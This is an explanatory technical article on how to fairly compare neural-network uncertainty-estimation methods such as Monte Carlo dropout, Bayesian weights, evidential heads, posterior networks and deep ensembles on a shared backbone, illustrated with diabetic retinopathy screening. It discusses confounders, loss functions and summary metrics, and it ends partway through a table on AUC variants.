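# Comparing uncertainty-estimation methods fairly on a shared backbone

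## What it means to compare uncertainty methods fairly

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning concerned with how far to trust each of a model's predictions. Dozens of methods exist for neural networks, and most papers that introduce one include a table in which it scores better than earlier methods. Such a table is hard to interpret without knowing what else differed between the networks. Networks with different uncertainty methods often also differ in size, training data, how carefully their settings were tuned, and when training stopped, all of which affect the scores. A fair comparison keeps these factors the same, so that a difference in score comes from the method.

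### Why the user of a classifier needs more than an answer

Diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness in people of working age. Early detection can prevent sight loss, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of large numbers of people, most of whom are healthy. A neural network can do the first reading of each photograph, returning a probability that the eye has sight-threatening retinopathy, which means moderate disease or worse on a clinical scale from 0 to 4. A model like this, which assigns an input to one of a fixed list of outcomes, is called a classifier.

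Suppose the classifier is right about nine photographs in ten. The clinic can't tell from that figure which photographs it got wrong. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) borrowed a solution from medical practice, where a junior doctor who is unsure of a case asks a senior colleague. They sorted the photographs by the network's uncertainty, set the most uncertain ones aside for an expert and scored the network on the rest. In detecting retinopathy of any grade, referring 20% of the photographs brought accuracy on the others to at least 90%, compared with about 87% when they chose the referred photographs at random.

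The gain depends on assigning high uncertainty to the photographs the model misclassifies. If the model confidently labels a diseased eye "healthy", no expert reviews it. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner et al., 2022) singles out these confident misses as particularly dangerous in automated diagnosis.

### From photograph to predictive distribution

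An image classifier has two parts. The backbone, usually much the larger, turns pixels into features, a list of numbers that summarise the image. The head, often a single layer, turns the features into one raw score per outcome. These raw scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of outcome $k$. Logits of 2 for "diseased" and 0 for "healthy" give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The formula guarantees that the probabilities add up to 1, but only a comparison with real outcomes can establish whether 88 of every 100 eyes with this score are diseased.

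Many uncertainty methods compute several such probabilities for the same photograph and average them. The predictive distribution is the set of probabilities a method finally assigns to the possible outcomes, after any averaging. Leibig and colleagues give three examples, each produced by passing one photograph repeatedly through a network with random parts switched off. For the first photograph, every pass gave a probability of disease of 1.0. The second had a mean probability of 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and was correctly classified as healthy. The third had a mean of 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and was wrongly classified as diseased. A plain network would have returned one number for each photograph, with no measure of spread.

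### Two sources of uncertainty, and unfamiliar inputs

A probability near one half can arise in different ways. The photograph may be blurred, or the eye may lie on the border between mild and moderate disease, where competent graders disagree. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with unlimited training data. Or the training set may have held too few eyes of this kind for the network to fit the right rule. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge about the right rule and could be reduced with more data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the two types.

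The distinction is appealing in practice because the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a heart recording. If the recording itself is ambiguous, a second opinion on it should in theory add nothing, and the clinic does better to take another recording. If the model lacks knowledge, a human expert or more training data can help. However, the boundary between the two kinds depends on how the problem is set up. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which many texts describe as irreducible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the usual scheme contains contradictions. De Jong and colleagues keep the scheme but conclude that current methods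 cannot adequately measure the two kinds separately in classification. A score labelled "epistemic" therefore still needs evidence that it tracks lack of knowledge.

Epistemic uncertainty ought to be high for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those drawn from a different source than the training data. Band and colleagues train on EyePACS, a collection of retina photographs from the United States, and test on APTOS, a noisier collection from India with different cameras and a different patient population. The task is the same, and each eye still has a correct label. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distinguish such shifted data from wholly foreign inputs, for which none of the classifier's labels is correct. A photograph of a hand given to the retina classifier would be one. An evaluator can check whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls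 on shifted data, but can check only whether uncertainty is high on foreign inputs, because accuracy has no meaning for them.

### How a network comes to have its settings

Developers divide their labelled data into three parts. They use the training set to fit the network's weights, which are its millions of adjustable numbers. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the network, and the test set to compute the final score. For the American photographs, Band and colleagues list 35,126 training, 10,906 validation and 42,670 test images.

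Most choices made on the validation set concern hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of each training step or the share of units that dropout switches off. Another is the choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from some point during training. Rerunning the same code with a different random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, gives a somewhat different network and score. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) separates the data seed, which controls how the data is divided into the three sets, from the model seed, which controls the randomness of training.

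### Four families of methods

Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of units at prediction time, repeats the prediction many times and averages the results. Bayesian neural networks replace single weight values with probability distributions and average the predictions from several draws. Evidential networks have a head that outputs, in one pass, a distribution over the possible class probabilities, which narrows as the evidence increases. Posterior networks output the same kind of distribution but derive its width from the density of training data around the input in feature space. Most comparisons also include a plain network with softmax probabilities and a deep ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks.

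These methods change different parts of a network or its use, and each change tends to bring others with it. A developer can apply Monte Carlo dropout to a finished network if it was trained with dropout. Bayesian weights can alter every layer. Evidential training changes the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and a posterior network needs an additional model of feature density.

### What else differs between two published results

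Suppose one paper reports a lower calibration error for an evidential network than another paper reports for dropout. At least seven things besides the method could explain the gap.

A fair comparison starts by giving every method the same architecture. *Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification* (2026) reports that evidential training often gave the best calibration on DenseNet169, a convolutional network. On a three-dimensional vision transformer, however, it reduced the class AUC to 0.50, compared with 0.83 for ordinary training. (Class AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.50 is chance.) Results from either architecture alone would give a misleading impression of the method. Model size should also match, because a Bayesian network needs a mean and a spread for each weight,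 while a plain network needs one number. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) narrowed their Bayesian network to fit the limit of 2.5 million parameters they set for every method.

Pretraining means starting from weights already fitted to another, usually larger, dataset. *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation*, a review of large pretrained medical models, notes that different pretraining strategies lead to different calibration. A new uncertainty head on a well-chosen pretrained backbone may therefore score well because of the backbone.

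The data split affects results more than many evaluations allow for. According to *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), most deep-learning evaluations vary only the random initial weights, although the split between training and test data contributes far more variance. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026), which covers 22 datasets on the behaviour of drug compounds, found that moving compounds between training and test data can change which method appears to lead. The ranking can also depend on the amount of training data. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on one small network. On their synthetic dataset, deep ensembles beat dropout with 30 training examples but lost to it with 50.

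Tuning, the search for good hyperparameters, favours whichever method receives more of it, and authors have an obvious reason to tune their own proposal more than the baselines. The metric used to choose the hyperparameters also matters. Ovadia and colleagues used the log-likelihood of the validation labels, which rewards good probabilities, while Band and colleagues used class AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The stopping rule matters too, because a network's probabilities can keep changing after its accuracy has levelled off. If one paper uses the last checkpoint and another uses the best validation checkpoint, their results may come from different stages of training.

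The result of a comparison also depends on the metric, so someone who chooses one metric after seeing the results can often determine which method wins. When Ovadia and colleagues tested methods on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, the methods had nearly the same accuracy but clearly different Brier scores, which measure the squared error of the probabilities.

The last item is the number of runs, which authors can easily leave out. *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same methods 50 times on each of several datasets to test how well a single run estimates the average. In the worst case, a plain network predicting bicycle rentals in Seoul, a single run had a typical relative error of 93.6% and came within 10% of the average only 5.9% of the time. The paper chose this case because the variance was highest there, so it doesn't show how bad a single run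 usually is.

### Varying one thing and holding the rest

A controlled comparison varies one of these items and holds the others fixed. When that item is the uncertainty method, the cleanest design uses the same weights for each method. Filos and colleagues did this for one pair. Their plain network and dropout network were the same trained models and differed only in whether dropout stayed on during prediction, so any gap between those two rows comes from the method.

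Methods that change the training cannot share trained weights, so the experimenter has to keep everything else that goes into training the same. Song, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, gave every candidate the same pretrained backbone, the same fixed split of the images and the same ten seeds, and recalibrated them all in the same way after training. Two candidates had the same architecture and differed only in whether the loss was evidential or ordinary. The researchers also widened their simple design to 2.41 million parameters, to match the elaborate design's 2.44 million, because a smaller network might have done worse for lack of capacity.

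"Holding the rest fixed" is ambiguous for hyperparameters. The drug-compound benchmark used one set of hyperparameters and one checkpoint for all its uncertainty methods, which made the full study feasible. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, instead searched for settings and a checkpoint separately for each method, on the same pretrained backbone. Shared settings show what a method adds to an already tuned network, but they favour methods that resemble that network. Searching separately shows what each method can do after its own tuning, provided the tuning effort was comparable. Separate searches with an equal budget and the same selection rule are the better design for readers choosing between methods.

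Even a well-controlled result holds only for the backbone on which it was obtained, as the lung-nodule figures make plain.

### How standard benchmarks developed

For much of the 2010s, researchers tested new Bayesian methods on the UCI datasets, small tables of a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Filos and colleagues complained in 2019 that methods that excelled on these datasets often failed in medical or automotive use.

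In the same year, Ovadia and colleagues standardised testing under dataset shift. They fixed an architecture for each dataset, covered images, text and advertising clicks, and altered the test images of two well-known collections with 16 types of distortion at 5 levels of intensity. They scored all methods with the same metrics and released the models' predictions so that others could compute other metrics. However, to get Bayesian weights to train on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, they had to remove one kind of layer and change another, so that network differed slightly from the others.

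*Uncertainty Baselines*, a software library by Nado, Band and colleagues (2021), standardised the experiment. It defines a benchmark as a base model, a training dataset and a set of metrics, and it supplied 83 baselines, from 19 methods on 9 tasks, with code, checkpoints and results over several seeds. The team built it because retrospective studies had repeatedly found that a simple baseline won once it was properly tuned. For retinopathy, they published the full tuning procedure, which ran two rounds of 50 trials and chose the winner by validation AUC. For most of the other tasks, they referred readers to each method's own paper for the tuning details, so some baselines may still have been tuned more thoroughly than others.

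| Benchmark | Network | Basis for choosing settings | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, 2019 | one architecture per dataset | validation log-likelihood (no such search on ImageNet) | 10 on handwritten digits |
| Filos and colleagues, 2019 | VGG type, 2.5 million parameters | separate tuning of each method | 9 |
| Nado and colleagues, 2021 (retinopathy task) | ResNet-50 | validation AUC | several |
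| Band and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet-50 | validation AUC | at least 6 |
| Mucsányi and colleagues, 2024 | pretrained ResNet-50 | validation performance, separately for each method | 5 |

The retinopathy rows show why scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. Filos and colleagues used a network with about a tenth as many parameters as the ResNet-50 that Band and colleagues used three years later, so we could learn little about dropout itself from a higher dropout score in the later study.

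*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a newer library, compares methods on a single vision transformer, trained three times, and makes the weights public. Researchers still have not agreed on a common procedure. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe scattered implementations, undocumented hyperparameter choices, and methods with the same goal being tested on different tasks, datasets and metrics.

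## Dropout, Bayesian, evidential and posterior networks on one backbone

Two uncertainty methods can share every layer of a backbone and still differ in the head, the loss, and how often each photograph passes through the network. To judge a comparison, a reader needs to know what each method adds. The example is again the retina classifier, with the outcomes "diseased" and "healthy". For each method, it helps to follow one photograph through the network and then one training step, in which the software computes the loss on a small batch of labelled photographs and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it.

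### The plain softmax network

The plain network's head is a single linear layer followed by the softmax. Logits of 2 and 0 give "diseased" a probability of 0.88, as before. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is 0.13 if the eye is diseased and 2.13 if it is healthy. The training step raises the correct label's logit in proportion to one minus that label's probability, which is 0.12 if the eye is diseased and 0.88 if it is healthy.

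The simplest uncertainty number is one minus the largest probability, here 0.12. Another is the entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

which is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when two outcomes are equally likely. For this photograph it is 0.37.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained copies of the plain network, so it needs no new layer or loss. Mucsányi and colleagues use five members, and Hofman and colleagues use ten.

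Ensemble members normally differ because each starts from its own random weights and is trained on the data in its own random order. A shared pretrained backbone removes the first difference, so when Hofman and colleagues start from a pretrained network, they rely on the randomness of training alone. Such an ensemble probably varies less than one trained from scratch, so its results may understate what ensembles can do.

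A variant that needs less compute gives one backbone several heads. Mucsányi and colleagues call it a shallow ensemble and train it by applying the cross-entropy to the average of the heads' predictions. Hofman and colleagues call it a "subensemble", keep the backbone fixed, and train only the ten linear heads.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Training computes the cross-entropy with randomly selected units switched off. At prediction time, a plain network uses all its units, whereas Monte Carlo dropout continues to switch units off at random and averages the predictions from $M$ passes. Hofman and colleagues use 100 passes and switch off each unit with probability 0.5.

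The Bayesian interpretation of this procedure treats each random mask as a draw from a distribution over weights. If $A$ is a layer's trained weight matrix and $r$ the dropout rate, one pass uses the matrix $W = A\,\mathrm{diag}(b)$, where each entry of $b$ is 1 with probability $1-r$ and 0 otherwise. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, write the matching loss for a batch of $B$ photographs out of $N$ as

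$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, W) + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy under one random mask. In the second, $q$ is the distribution over weights that dropout produces, and $p_0$ is the prior, a distribution chosen before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ is from $p_0$. For dropout, it is approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights plus a term that depends only on the dropout rate. If the rate is fixed, that term is constant, and the loss is the cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights that many developers already use.

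The resulting spread depends on the dropout rate and the size of the weights. Suppose a unit adds 2 to the "diseased" logit when it is on and nothing when it is off, and the dropout rate is one half. (This example ignores the rescaling of surviving units that most software applies.) The unit's contribution then has a standard deviation of 1, which would double if the weight were twice as large. Gal and colleagues point out that, at a fixed rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which soon harms the fit to the data. Their variant learns the rate along with the weights. It replaces the on-off switch with a continuous random value between 0 and 1, so that the software can compute how a small change in the rate would change the loss.

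### Bayesian weights

Ideally, a Bayesian network's distribution over weights would be the posterior, which is the prior updated on the training data. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods substitute simpler distributions, which they find in different ways.

Variational networks learn it by training. In the usual "mean-field" form, each weight gets its own normal distribution, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. For each training step the software draws a random number $\varepsilon$ from the standard normal distribution, sets the weight to $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, passes the batch through the network, and adjusts both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

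$$\mathrm{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln p(\text{labels} \mid \text{photographs}, w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

"Evidence" here means the probability that the model assigns to the training labels, averaged over the prior. The ELBO is a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability. Negating the ELBO and dividing it by $N$ gives the same objective as the dropout loss above, except that $q$ now uses normal distributions instead of random masks.

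In the ELBO, the expected log-likelihood favours a small $\sigma$ because noisy weights spoil predictions, while the KL term favours a $\sigma$ near the prior's. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Hofman and colleagues centre both the prior and the starting distribution on the pretrained weights, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the prior and 0.001 for the starting distribution. The KL term then starts at $\ln 50 - \tfrac12 \approx 3.4$ per weight. A ResNet-50 has about 20 weights for every ImageNet training image, so without further scaling the penalty would start at nearly 70 per image, whereas the cross-entropy of a trained network is around 1. This helps explain why variational networks are hard to train at this scale and why the scaling of the KL term matters.

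Centring the prior on the pretrained weights also makes the shared backbone part of the Bayesian model's assumptions. On CIFAR-10 the same library centres the prior on zero. At prediction time it draws 100 sets of weights and averages the results.

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It uses the trained weights as the mean of a normal distribution and derives the spread from the curvature of the loss around them. If the loss, summed over the training data, has a second derivative of 100 in some direction, a small change in that direction raises the loss noticeably, and the variance there is 1/100. In a flatter direction with a second derivative of 1, the variance is 1. For many weights, the covariance matrix is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives.

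Mucsányi and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to the last layer only and choose the width of the prior by cross-validation. The backbone's weights stay unchanged, which makes last-layer Laplace one of the cleanest methods to compare with the plain network. But it cannot represent uncertainty about the features, because it treats the backbone as known. The recommended way to turn the distribution over weights into predictions would also have taken about 450 GB of GPU memory on ImageNet, so the team sampled weights instead.

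SWAG, short for Stochastic Weight Averaging–Gaussian, estimates the spread of plausible weights from how the weights change during training. The experimenter trains a finished or nearly finished network for further epochs (full passes through the training data) and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. The average of the checkpoints becomes the mean of a normal distribution over all the weights, and their variation determines its covariance. Mucsányi and colleagues draw 30 sets of weights from this distribution. A ResNet contains batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features using averages stored during training, and those averages don't fit newly drawn weights. The team therefore recomputes them for each draw on a tenth of the training data, which adds up to three full passes through the training set before testing begins.

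Their benchmark of nineteen methods has no network with variational weights. Its results for Laplace and SWAG say little about how one would do.

### Evidential heads

An evidential head outputs a Dirichlet distribution, whose samples are probability vectors, such as 0.9 for "diseased" and 0.1 for "healthy". The Dirichlet has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ for each class $c$. If $\alpha_0$ is the sum of these parameters, the mean probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, and the distribution narrows as $\alpha_0$ grows. When every $\alpha_c$ is 1, all probability vectors are equally likely.

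Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced the standard evidential network in 2018. The backbone and linear layer are unchanged, but the head turns each logit $z_c$ into non-negative evidence, for instance $e_c = \exp(z_c)$, and sets $\alpha_c = 1 + e_c$. The evidence works like a count of training cases of that class. Logits of 2 and 0 give evidence of 7.4 and 1, so $\alpha = (8.4, 2)$ and the mean probability of disease is 0.81, compared with 0.88 from the softmax. The usual uncertainty measure is the vacuity, which is the number of classes divided by $\alpha_0$, the sum of the $\alpha_c$. Here it is $2/10.4 = 0.19$. It is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates.

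The loss, as Mucsányi and colleagues restate it, has three parts. With $m_c = \alpha_c/\alpha_0$, and with $y_c$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, it is

$$L = \sum_c (y_c - m_c)^2 + \sum_c \frac{m_c(1-m_c)}{\alpha_0 + 1} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

The first sum is the squared error of the mean, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet. In the KL penalty, $\tilde\alpha$ is $\alpha$ with the correct class's entry reset to 1, so the penalty falls only on evidence for wrong classes. If the eye in the example is diseased and $\lambda = 1$, the three terms are 0.07, 0.03 and 0.19. Most of the loss comes from the single unit of evidence for "healthy", and the training step reduces that evidence.

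The weight $\lambda$ usually starts at zero and rises during training. Mucsányi and colleagues let it rise to 1 on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet that value stopped the network from learning, because the size of the penalty depends on the number of classes. They settled on 0.001 for ImageNet. Hofman and colleagues use 0.01, so although both papers train an evidential ResNet-50 on ImageNet, their penalty weights differ tenfold.

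### Posterior networks

A posterior network's Dirichlet distribution takes its evidence from the density of the training data. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, compress the features into a short latent vector $v$ and fit a probability density to the latent vectors of each class. The parameters are then

$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, p(v \mid c)$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training cases in class $c$. For the densities they use normalizing flows. A normalizing flow starts from a simple distribution, such as the normal, and bends it through a chain of invertible transformations while keeping account of the change in volume, so that the total probability remains 1.

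Suppose the training set has 500 photographs of each class, and the densities at a new photograph's latent vector are 0.1 for "diseased" and 0.02 for "healthy". The evidence is 50 and 10, so $\alpha = (51, 11)$ and the mean probability of disease is $51/62 = 0.82$. Now suppose the latent vector is farther from the training data, so that both densities are lower but their ratio stays at five to one.

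| Densities | $\alpha$ | Mean probability of disease | Standard deviation | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.02 | (51, 11) | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 and 0.002 | (6, 2) | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 and 0.0002 | (1.5, 1.1) | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| near zero | about (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

A classifier that used only the ratio of the densities would give 0.83 in the first three rows. The posterior network's mean is a weighted average of that 0.83 and 0.5, and the weight on 0.5 equals the vacuity, so the mean approaches 0.5 as the data become sparser. An evidential head's mean also approaches 0.5 as its evidence approaches zero, but nothing in the head makes the evidence approach zero far from the data.

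The training loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet, minus a small multiple of the Dirichlet's entropy:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\left[-\ln \pi_y\right] - \lambda\, H\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\big)$$

The average has a closed form, so it needs no sampling. For a diseased eye with $\alpha = (51, 11)$ it is 0.197, slightly above a plain network's loss of 0.195 for the same mean. With $\alpha = (1, 1)$ it is 1, compared with 0.69 for a plain network that outputs one half. This loss therefore penalises having little evidence even when the mean is unchanged. Each training step both moves the latent vectors towards regions where their own class is dense and adjusts the densities to fit the vectors. The entropy term favours wide distributions and keeps the evidence from growing unnecessarily. Charpentier and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.00001 and found the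 results fairly insensitive to that choice. With a weight of 1, the loss would be a negative ELBO for a distribution over one photograph's class probabilities rather than over the network's weights.

The argument for the design is that a density integrates to 1, so the evidence for a class, summed over the whole latent space, equals its number of training cases, 500 in the example. A flow that puts high density where training cases lie must leave little for the rest. Charpentier and colleagues contrasted this with prior networks, an earlier Dirichlet method that trains on OOD examples, in which the total evidence over all inputs has no limit and can far exceed the number of real observations.

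The same objection applies to an evidential head, because its evidence is a function of the logits and its KL penalty acts only on training photographs. If an unfamiliar photograph produces features twice as large as usual, a logit of 5 can become 10, which raises exponential evidence from 148 to about 22,000. The posterior network's limit holds in latent space, not in the space of photographs. If the encoder maps a picture of a hand to the region where healthy retinas lie, the picture receives as much evidence as a healthy retina.

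### From a distribution to one number

Referring the most uncertain photographs to an expert requires one number per photograph. Every method here ends with a predictive distribution, and the entropy of that distribution is one candidate. For methods that also describe a spread around it, the entropy splits into two parts. If $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ are the probability vectors from $M$ passes or members and $\bar p$ is their average, then

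$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big) + I$$

The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty within single predictions. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the predictions disagree. Two photographs can have the same average probability of disease, 0.5, and hence the same total entropy, 0.69, but different mutual information. If every pass gives 0.5 for the first photograph, its expected entropy is 0.69 and its mutual information is zero. If half the passes give 0.95 for the second and half give 0.05, its expected entropy is 0.20 and its mutual information is 0.49.

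Researchers usually interpret expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. This assumes that the spread across forward passes matches the range of rules consistent with the data. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that the two can differ when the prior is misspecified or the approximation is inaccurate.

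A Dirichlet distribution allows the same split without sampling. For $\alpha = (51, 11)$, the expected entropy is 0.46 and the mutual information is 0.01. For $\alpha = (1, 1)$, which represents no evidence, they are 0.50 and 0.19. The supposedly aleatoric part is still larger, even though the vacuity is at its maximum of 1. With two classes and no parameter below 1, the mutual information cannot exceed 0.19, whereas the disagreeing dropout passes reached 0.49, so a threshold tuned on one method's mutual information is meaningless for the other's. Metrics such as failure AUROC, the probability that a wrong prediction receives a higher uncertainty than a correct one, avoid this problem because they depend only on how the photographs are ranked by uncertainty.

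How predictions rank by uncertainty can depend on the measure used. With two outcomes, entropy and one minus the largest probability always give the same ranking, but with three they can disagree. For example, (0.50, 0.50, 0) is more uncertain than (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) by one minus the largest probability (0.50 against 0.45), but less uncertain by entropy (0.69 against 1.00 nats).

This makes the choice of summary number a confounder in comparisons between methods. Charpentier and colleagues trained dropout and posterior networks on CIFAR-10 with the same small convolutional architecture and tested how well each could separate those images from photographs of house numbers. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. When both methods used the largest mean probability, dropout scored 72.9 and the posterior network 72.8. For the "epistemic" comparison,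 the posterior network used its total evidence $\alpha_0$ and dropout used the variance of its passes. Dropout then fell to 41.7 while the posterior network stayed at 72.8, so the 31-point gap comes entirely from the change in the number used to summarize the dropout network's output.

On VGG16, a larger architecture, the posterior network led by more than 20 points on both scores, so its advantage there did not depend on this choice.

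Mucsányi and colleagues tried to remove the confounder by computing up to fourteen summary numbers for every method that outputs a distribution, including entropies, largest probabilities, several measures of disagreement, and the vacuity, which they extended to other methods by treating exponentiated logits as evidence. For each task they reported the best-performing number, which was often not the theoretically recommended one. With a Gaussian-process head, which places a distribution over the logits, the expected entropy detected distorted images better than the measures of disagreement. Among the distribution-based methods, the shallow ensemble was the best at detecting distorted images, but its performance fell to the level of the plain network when the team restricted it to the numbers prescribed under the entropy split.

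The paper advises treating the summary number as a hyperparameter, but this can favor methods that output a distribution. These methods have many chances to find a good number, while methods that output a single vector, such as temperature scaling, were scored on one standard choice. Experimenters who follow the advice should choose the number on validation data and count the attempts like any other tuning.

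Hofman and colleagues instead choose the uncertainty score in advance for each task. To reject doubtful predictions, they use total uncertainty, which for dropout, ensembles, Bayesian weights and evidential heads is the entropy of the predictive distribution. Their posterior network has no total uncertainty score, so they use one minus its largest mean probability. For OOD detection, they use mutual information for the sampling methods and vacuity for the evidential head and the posterior network. These are sensible defaults, but a single chart of the results still compares different quantities. The simplest safeguard is to report each method's preferred score alongside one that can be computed for every method, such as the entropy of the predictive distribution.

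### What a shared backbone leaves unequal

A "shared backbone" can mean that all methods start from the same weights or that they end with the same weights. Mucsányi and colleagues start from one pretrained ResNet-50 and train each method for 50 epochs with its own loss. The evidential network's backbone is trained with a squared-error loss and the dropout network's with cross-entropy, so their features differ even though their architecture is the same. Freezing the backbone would keep the features the same, but it puts some methods at a disadvantage.

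Charpentier and colleagues measured that disadvantage on Sensorless Drive, a tabular dataset with 49 input features. They compared training a posterior network jointly with training only its flows on a frozen, already trained encoder. Accuracy was about 98% either way, but the epistemic score for OOD detection was 88.7 with joint training and 71.8 with the frozen encoder. Without a batch-normalisation layer between encoder and flows, the frozen version's accuracy fell to 15%, apparently because the flows assigned almost no density to the latent vectors. Poor results from a posterior network on a frozen backbone may therefore be due to the freezing.

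Added layers are even harder to equalise. Density estimation works poorly in high dimensions, so a posterior network needs a narrow latent vector, and Charpentier and colleagues saw performance fall when they made it too wide. Hofman and colleagues use 6 dimensions on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet, whereas the plain head of a ResNet-50 uses 2,048 features. On ImageNet, the posterior network therefore has to distinguish 1,000 classes using only 16 numbers, and a loss of accuracy could come from this bottleneck alone. A plain softmax network with the same 16-dimensional layer would be a useful control.

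Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weights to limit how much the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, so a network that uses it no longer has quite the same backbone as one without it. Methods that judge unfamiliarity by distance or density in feature space use it so that photographs far from the training data keep features that are far away too. One such method, SNGP, combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian-process head. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this head with and without spectral normalisation, so readers can separate the effect of the head from that of the normalisation.

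An uncertainty method can raise or lower a network's parameter count. Mean-field Bayesian weights roughly double it, and a five-member ensemble multiplies it by five. In the original posterior network, the flows added only 80 parameters per class to an encoder with up to 138 million. On ImageNet, the posterior head can be much smaller than the ordinary one. Six radial transformations in 16 dimensions need 108 parameters per class, or 108,000 in all, while the usual final layer of a ResNet-50 has about two million.

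The largest differences are in computing time. The table gives the average time per batch that Mucsányi and colleagues report for ImageNet. Their text and captions describe these timings differently, and the figures for Laplace and the ensemble may include the time taken to build the method, so only the rough ordering of the methods is reliable.

| Method | Backbone weights | Backbone passes per photograph | Seconds per batch |
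|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | one set | 1 | 0.06 |
| Evidential head | one set, different loss | 1 | 0.08 |
| Posterior network | one set, different loss | 1 | 0.08 |
| Last-layer Laplace | the plain network's own | 1 | 0.39 |
| Deep ensemble | five sets | 5 | 0.48 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one set, trained with dropout | one per random mask | 2.1 |
| SWAG | 30 sets drawn from a distribution | 30 | 2.9 |

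Dropout took about 35 times as long as the plain network to make predictions. Where dropout acts only in the head, the software can compute the features once and repeat just the last layers. This removes most of the extra time, but the features no longer vary between passes. Training a five-member ensemble takes five complete runs, compared with one for a dropout network. On CIFAR-10, Mucsányi and colleagues trained the methods with spectral normalisation for 250 epochs and most others for 200, following the schedules of earlier work.

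A dropout network run with five masks uses as many forward passes as a five-member ensemble, but the ensemble has had five times the training. Training the dropout network for five times as many epochs would match the total, but the networks compared would then be at different stages of training. Since no setting equalises both training and passes without this mismatch, a comparison should state the training time and the number of passes next to each score.

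## Why accuracy and AUC can match while reliability differs

Most comparisons of uncertainty methods report accuracy and AUC first. Two methods can match on both even when a clinic could safely act on only one method's probabilities, because accuracy and AUC barely depend on the size of the probabilities. Papers on uncertainty also use "AUC" for three different quantities, which makes their tables easy to misread.

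### Three quantities called AUC

AUC, or AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives above a threshold against the share of negatives above it, as the threshold moves from high to low. For the scores $s^+$ of a random positive and $s^-$ of a random negative, the area is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac12 P(s^+ = s^-)$$

What the AUC measures depends on what the score is and what counts as a positive.

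| Quantity | Score | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class AUC | probability of disease | diseased eyes | healthy eyes |
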